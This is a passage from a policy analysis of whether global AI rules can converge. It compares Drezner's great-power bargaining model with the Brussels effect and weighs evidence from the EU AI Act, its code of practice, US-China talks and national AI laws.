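With China's rise, any global rule on harmful content would now need the consent of a government that counts insults to national heroes as harmful, while American law protects much speech that other countries restrict. These disagreements extend to rules on what chatbots may say, because chatbots produce the same kinds of speech. They matter less for tests of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, since no government wants to make that easier for its enemies.

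Drezner also thought that resentment of American spying would prevent Washington from rallying allies behind its content rules. In 2013 Edward Snowden had revealed that the US spied on its allies' communications, and several allies responded by demanding that companies keep personal data within national borders. Drezner expected China's aggressive diplomacy to put off potential partners too. The ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 gives allies a new reason to distrust the US, because a foreign bank or hospital that relies on an American model could lose it overnight. But countries without leading models of their own still have to get them from elsewhere. The US and China can therefore attract customers even where they are not trusted, which makes rival blocs more likely in AI than in content moderation.

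Lobbying was the third obstacle. Drezner argued that social networks tend towards monopoly because each new user makes the network more useful to the others. The winners can then afford long political fights and hire experts whom governments cannot match. AI companies have similar money and expertise, but chatbot users gain much less from a product's popularity and can switch more easily. A CERRE paper finds that private power in AI is more contested than policymakers assume, although two of the paper's supporters have an interest in that conclusion. In June 2026, the American government kept a leading model from foreign users against its developer's commercial interest. AI companies may therefore be able to block consumer protection through lobbying, but not national security policy.

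### Which issues are cheap to agree on?

Technical standards are the most promising area for convergence. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip found in 2023 that technical AI standards are easy to share, much as Drezner had found for internet protocols. For example, the EU and China both require developers to label synthetic content in a machine-detectable form, so a common format would save work without affecting either side's politics. Sharing a standard is harder when it settles a political question, such as how much bias in hiring software is acceptable.

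A common rule on speech would require changes that at least the US and China would not accept. On civil rights, the EU would have to abandon the purpose of its Act, or the US government would have to accept duties of the kind it is fighting in Colorado. Agreement is harder still on industrial advantage, because each power partly wants the others to fall behind. A common rule on chip exports that left everyone equally well supplied would defeat the point of export controls.

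Loss of control differs from Drezner's coordination game because each power may gain by cheating on an agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two powers each get 8 if both hold back from building systems they cannot control, and 0 if both race to build them. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, so there is a bargaining core, but each does better still by racing while the other holds back. An agreement would therefore need inspections as well as consent. If the powers came to see racing alone as worth less than 8, because an uncontrolled system would endanger its owner too, they could keep the agreement as long as each trusted the other to do the same. The forecast therefore depends on how dangerous governments think the technology is, which the model does not explain.

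### The international agreements so far

No existing effort is yet a great-power concert on AI.

| Effort | Great powers involved | Closest outcome in Drezner's model |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) and G7 code of conduct (2023) | US and EU | A club in membership, but too weak for a club standard |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | US and EU | Sham, unless members apply it strictly |
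| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed 2025) | China | Possible start of a rival standard |
| US-China talks (autumn 2026) | US and China | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact (proposed 2026) | Potentially all three | Undecided |

The G7 code asks developers of advanced AI to assess risks and report on their safeguards, but it is voluntary. To make it a club standard, members would also have to press outsiders to comply, as they did over money laundering. Agreement between Washington and Brussels no longer amounts to a great-power concert without China.

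The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty but requires little adjustment. It exempts national security and lets each government choose how to address the conduct of private companies. The EU can rely on the AI Act to comply, while the US, which signed under President Biden, could ratify it without adopting anything similar.

China proposed its organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries. It would create a rival standard only if its members adopted common rules.

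The talks between the United States and China involve the two powers with the strongest AI industries. After the November 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included this. Axios had reported in September that the two sides were setting up a channel for AI incidents. Neither side has to change its laws to set up such a channel, which helps explain why it was easier to agree on.

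Britain's proposal, the Manchester Compact, is broader. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, to which all three great powers belong. The US and China would both have to make concessions to allow independent checks, because the US now tests models in secret and China is tightening control over its technology. A compact without those checks would require almost no concessions from them and would probably change almost nothing.

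### How do other forecasts compare?

Huq also expects rules to converge only on less important questions, but for another reason. He thinks digital regulation matters less than military power, energy and raw materials, and that these low stakes make some agreement possible. He calls the EU a "regulatory simulacra state", meaning that it can pass strict laws easily because it has few digital companies to object and leaves most enforcement to national authorities. Five years after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, roughly 85 percent of the complaints filed with those authorities were still undecided.

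The Omnibus is evidence against part of this argument. The AI Act also binds companies that use AI or build it into their products, including many in Europe, whose complaints helped to delay the law. Huq's ranking of the stakes is also out of date. He suggested that a great power could perhaps manage without generative AI, but the United States and China now treat advanced AI as a strategic asset in their export policies. By his own reasoning, higher stakes should leave less room for agreement.

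Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. Many countries could regulate separately and tolerate some evasion, or governments could negotiate common rules. One power's rules could spread through companies, as in the Brussels effect, or AI could split into national markets with separate products. Drezner's scheme has no separate category for tolerated evasion. In Lancieri and colleagues' game, companies choose whether to comply, evade or leave, and regulators then decide whether to pursue evaders. A law can therefore fail even at home if enforcing it costs too much.

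Writing in 2025, they expected "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence in computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where it benefits them, especially within blocs of allies. This is close to what Drezner's model implies. But they thought the US would drive fragmentation by deregulating and drawing companies away from stricter countries. By 2026 the US was also dividing the market by deciding who could use American models. Lancieri and colleagues considered a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, though in their framework, unlike Drezner's, companies can spread EU rules while the great powers still disagree.

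## Has the EU AI Act spread despite great-power disagreement?

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most detailed forecast of a Brussels effect for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before the AI Act became law or ChatGPT was released. Working from the Commission's draft, they thought large American technology companies would probably apply some of its rules worldwide, especially to high-risk systems, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They also thought other governments would probably copy parts of the law.

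### The 2022 forecast

In the earlier example of Bradford's theory, a company sold its EU version everywhere because extending it cost only 10, while a second version would have cost 15. Siegmann and Anderljung worked out what these two costs depend on in AI.

The cost of a second version of an AI product depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to split. If EU rules require different training data, a company may have to train and test two models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $4.6 million, and leading models now cost far more. A second version costs almost nothing if the rules require only an on-screen notice. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

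Extending the EU version to other markets costs less when the cost of compliance doesn't rise with the number of users. A company can use one risk-management procedure on every continent, but it needs more human reviewers as it gains customers. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected duties such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to spread, and thought companies could limit some human oversight to Europe. Among products, they were most confident about medical devices, because a company that changes a device for one market may have to repeat expensive clinical studies. They thought companies were unlikely to extend the EU version of credit scoring and most government systems, which they already adapt to each country.

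It is too early to judge the main part of this forecast because, under the Digital Omnibus, companies do not yet have to follow the high-risk duties even in Europe. The Act's bans, labelling rules and duties for general-purpose models do apply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes wider enforcement starting that month. Most of the evidence so far concerns general-purpose models, for which the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules. Siegmann and Anderljung said only that there might be an effect for these models too.

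Enforcement has barely begun. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was describing criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Bradford's theory requires a regulator that can punish companies, and the AI Office has had only four months to show that it can.

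### Who signed the code of practice?

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

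Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act, but has to prove its compliance in another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

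Most of the big American developers signed a European code that their own government disliked. Both theories can explain this, because both hold that companies follow the rules of a large market to keep selling there. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* counts EU countries among the company's top markets for subscribers. The signatures would favour Bradford's theory over Drezner's only if the code also changed what these companies do outside Europe.

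The clearest sign of such a change is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet both the EU code and California's law on the most capable models. The framework describes one testing process for each model, whatever the market. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, follows California's law, and its four types of risk follow the EU code: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

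California's law does not cover manipulation as a separate risk, and in 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its own safety policy. The EU code is therefore the most likely reason the new framework covers manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So far, the code has affected OpenAI's documentation on manipulation more clearly than its testing.

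Most of the other safety measures are older than the code. When Anthropic signed, it said that the safety frameworks the code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, matched the code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. A similar comparison, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), includes a safety framework from Meta, which had refused to sign. Signing the code therefore cannot be the main reason American developers have such frameworks.

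Together, these documents are weak evidence for Bradford. American developers follow procedures worldwide that satisfy the EU, as Bradford would expect, but they had many of them before the EU required any, and California now requires some too. Stronger evidence would be a costly test or safeguard that a company introduced because of the code and then applied to users everywhere.

### Which parts of an AI system can companies divide by market?

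The code's safety chapter was always likely to affect users outside Europe, because it applies to the model itself and most developers offer the same model everywhere. Other duties apply to parts of a product that a company can easily vary by country.

| Part of the system | Example of an EU duty | Can a company confine the change to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Follow a policy that respects EU copyright law | Only by training a second model, if the policy changes the training data |
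| Model-level tests | Assess the most capable models for severe risks | Hardly, because the results describe the same model everywhere |
| Security | Protect the most capable models from theft | Hardly, because a thief could take the model from any site |
| Later adjustments and filters | Prevent a system from producing banned content | Often, at moderate cost |
| Notices and labels | Tell people that they are talking to a machine | Yes, cheaply |
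| Features and access | Keep banned uses off the EU market | Yes, by account or location |

A rule that is hard to apply in only one market will not necessarily spread, because a company may resist it more if it would affect the whole business. xAI did not sign the copyright chapter, which could affect training and therefore the model that every customer uses. The company still has to comply with the Act's copyright duties, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

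Companies confine the Act's bans to Europe. OpenAI tells customers in its *EU AI Act* guidance to avoid prohibited practices "where the EU AI Act applies". Siegmann and Anderljung expected the bans to have little effect abroad, and on this evidence they were right. Both theories allow for this result, because a company loses little by permitting a use in one country and forbidding it in another.

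Companies could also confine labels on synthetic content to Europe at little cost, but OpenAI seems to be using them more widely. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company is extending its hidden markers from images to audio and working towards text, in line with a second EU code on labelling, and mentions no limit to Europe. More than 180 organisations have signed that code, according to Xinhua. If labelling becomes normal worldwide, however, Bradford's theory will not be the only explanation, because China also requires such labels and Drezner expects technical standards to converge when they cost little to adopt.

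Apple, by contrast, announced in June 2026 that it would not bring Siri AI, its new assistant, to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for a later launch. Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple said equal access would expose users' data to other companies' assistants, and proposed a solution that it would introduce over 18 months. The Commission called the plan a request for an exemption and said that nothing in the law prevented the launch. Chen (2026) reported in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that users in China also faced a delay.

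The dispute concerns a different law, so it is not evidence for or against the spread of the AI Act. But it does show a weakness in Bradford's first condition, that the EU market is too big to leave. Apple could hold back one feature and keep selling phones there. AI companies can do the same with a single model or function, so the EU may have less influence over each product than the size of its market suggests.

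### Have other governments copied the Act?

Few governments have copied the Act, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that looked for imitators in the Act's first year. CEPA found EU-style laws in Peru and similar drafts in Brazil and Canada. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan had chosen lighter approaches.

How far the EU AI Act has spread depends on what counts as a copy. The Act's risk-based outline is easy to borrow, but its core binding rules are more demanding. They impose outright bans, require checks and technical documents before sale, and set fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

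| Jurisdiction | Status | What resembles the EU Act | What is missing or weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Duties for "high-impact" systems; labels on AI content | No bans or compulsory outside audits; fines of at most about €21,000 |
| Japan | Passed in May 2025 | Little beyond general aims | No fines; relies on voluntary cooperation |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Risk tiers, including a banned one | Some high-risk duties weakened under industry pressure |
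| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Never became law |
| Peru | Law passed in 2023, detailed rules in 2025 | Lists of banned and high-risk uses | Little capacity to enforce them |
| Colorado | Passed in 2024; start later postponed to June 2026 | Duties for makers and users of high-risk systems | Covers mainly discrimination; no official check before sale |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports for the most capable models | Fines of at most $1 million per violation; no risk tiers |
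| New York | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

South Korea does not fit either theory well. It exports a great deal, so Drezner would expect it to adjust to a large market, and Bradford would expect its exporters to lobby for EU-style rules. Yet it copied the AI Act's outline and labels and left out the expensive checks before sale. One reason may be that a country gains little by copying the Act. EU-style privacy laws can make data transfers from the EU easier, but copying the AI Act brings no equivalent benefit, apart from possible agreements that would let foreign bodies certify products. Korean companies that sell in Europe must follow the Act whatever Korean law requires, so a full copy at home would mainly add costs for companies that do not export.

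In the earlier numerical example, the small country's gain from matching the great power would be well below 20 and might not cover its adjustment cost of 15. This explanation uses Drezner's logic, but the result does not look like the rival standards he describes. Japan and Britain have declined to copy the EU, but they have not joined an American camp, because the US has no general federal AI law for them to adopt.

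Norway, by contrast, is adopting the whole Act. It belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members apply most of the EU's single-market law, so its treaty obligations explain this choice better than either theory does. Switzerland, which is outside the area, plans to implement the Council of Europe's convention through small changes to existing laws.

CEPA's survey gives other reasons for the lack of imitators: the Act is complicated, it came before most international talks had produced results, and it makes companies pay for compliance before they have earned anything. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, adds that some governments lack the experts to apply such a law and that others deliberately seek local solutions. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that many countries now want their own models, trained in their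 own languages. These countries have a domestic industry to protect, or hope to have one soon, which raises their adjustment costs in Drezner's sense.

State laws in the US give some support to Bradford's argument. Almada reports that US lawyers have described Colorado's law as influenced by the EU, and of the state laws it comes closest to the EU's rules for high-risk AI. But Colorado postponed it, and the federal government is now fighting it in court. Drezner would expect this federal resistance from a great power that faces high adjustment costs.

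California and New York regulate the most capable models in much the same way as the safety chapter of the EU code. All three drew on policies that AI companies had already published, so the similarity does not show that the states copied the EU. Bradford argues that complying with EU rules can lead companies to lobby for similar rules at home, because those rules would raise their domestic rivals' costs. Anthropic supported California's law and wants a federal one, but it proposes "lightweight" requirements for only the largest developers, so its smaller American rivals would face no added costs.

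Siegmann and Anderljung correctly predicted that the US federal government would not copy the Act. They also thought it plausible that EU rules would reach American states, especially California, and Colorado's law supports that more clearly than California's does. So far, they have overestimated how much the Act would spread to the EU's other trading partners. They thought China was more likely than the US to borrow from the Act, but Almada finds that China has largely taken its own approach.

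### Is the Brussels effect reviving?

The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article, makes a more hopeful case. It cites Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and more of these are in the United States than in any other country.

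These figures show that foreign companies have noticed the Act, but not that it has changed what they do outside Europe. An American company that sells in Europe has to consider the Act, and may mention it only as a legal risk. The article concedes that mentions are not the real test. A better test would compare the same company's products inside and outside the EU, before and after a duty took effect. For high-risk systems, no one can make the full comparison until 2028.

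Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU is setting a world standard. On this view, governments face similar problems with a technology that none of them fully understands, so they try different rules, watch the results and borrow what works. Crum argues that the Act suits this process because it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves many details open. The EU has also borrowed from others, taking its definition of an AI system from the OECD and building its code of practice on company policies.

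Crum's theory explains partial copying better than Drezner's or Bradford's does, but it is also harder to refute, because almost any resemblance between two laws could count as learning. The theory also requires that governments have results to learn from. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied, so it could borrow from the Act's text but not from the EU's experience of applying it. A better test will be whether governments change their laws after seeing how the high-risk rules work. The EU's delay of those rules fits Crum's view that governments adjust as they go.

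Almada and Anca Radu, another legal scholar, argue that if the Act did become a world standard, it could weaken some of the rights it is meant to protect. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its rules for product safety. Those rules work well for a machine that may injure someone, because engineers can estimate how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. It is much harder to quantify unfair treatment by a hiring system or a gradual loss of privacy. A country that copied the Act might neglect other protections because it assumed that a certified system respects people's rights.

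The Act's risk categories have so far spread further than the certification that worries Almada and Radu. Peru has lists of banned and high-risk uses but little capacity to enforce them, and South Korea's largest fine would matter little to a big company. Like Drezner's sham standards, national laws can have little effect. Counting countries with EU-style laws, without checking what those laws make companies do, would therefore overstate the Act's influence.
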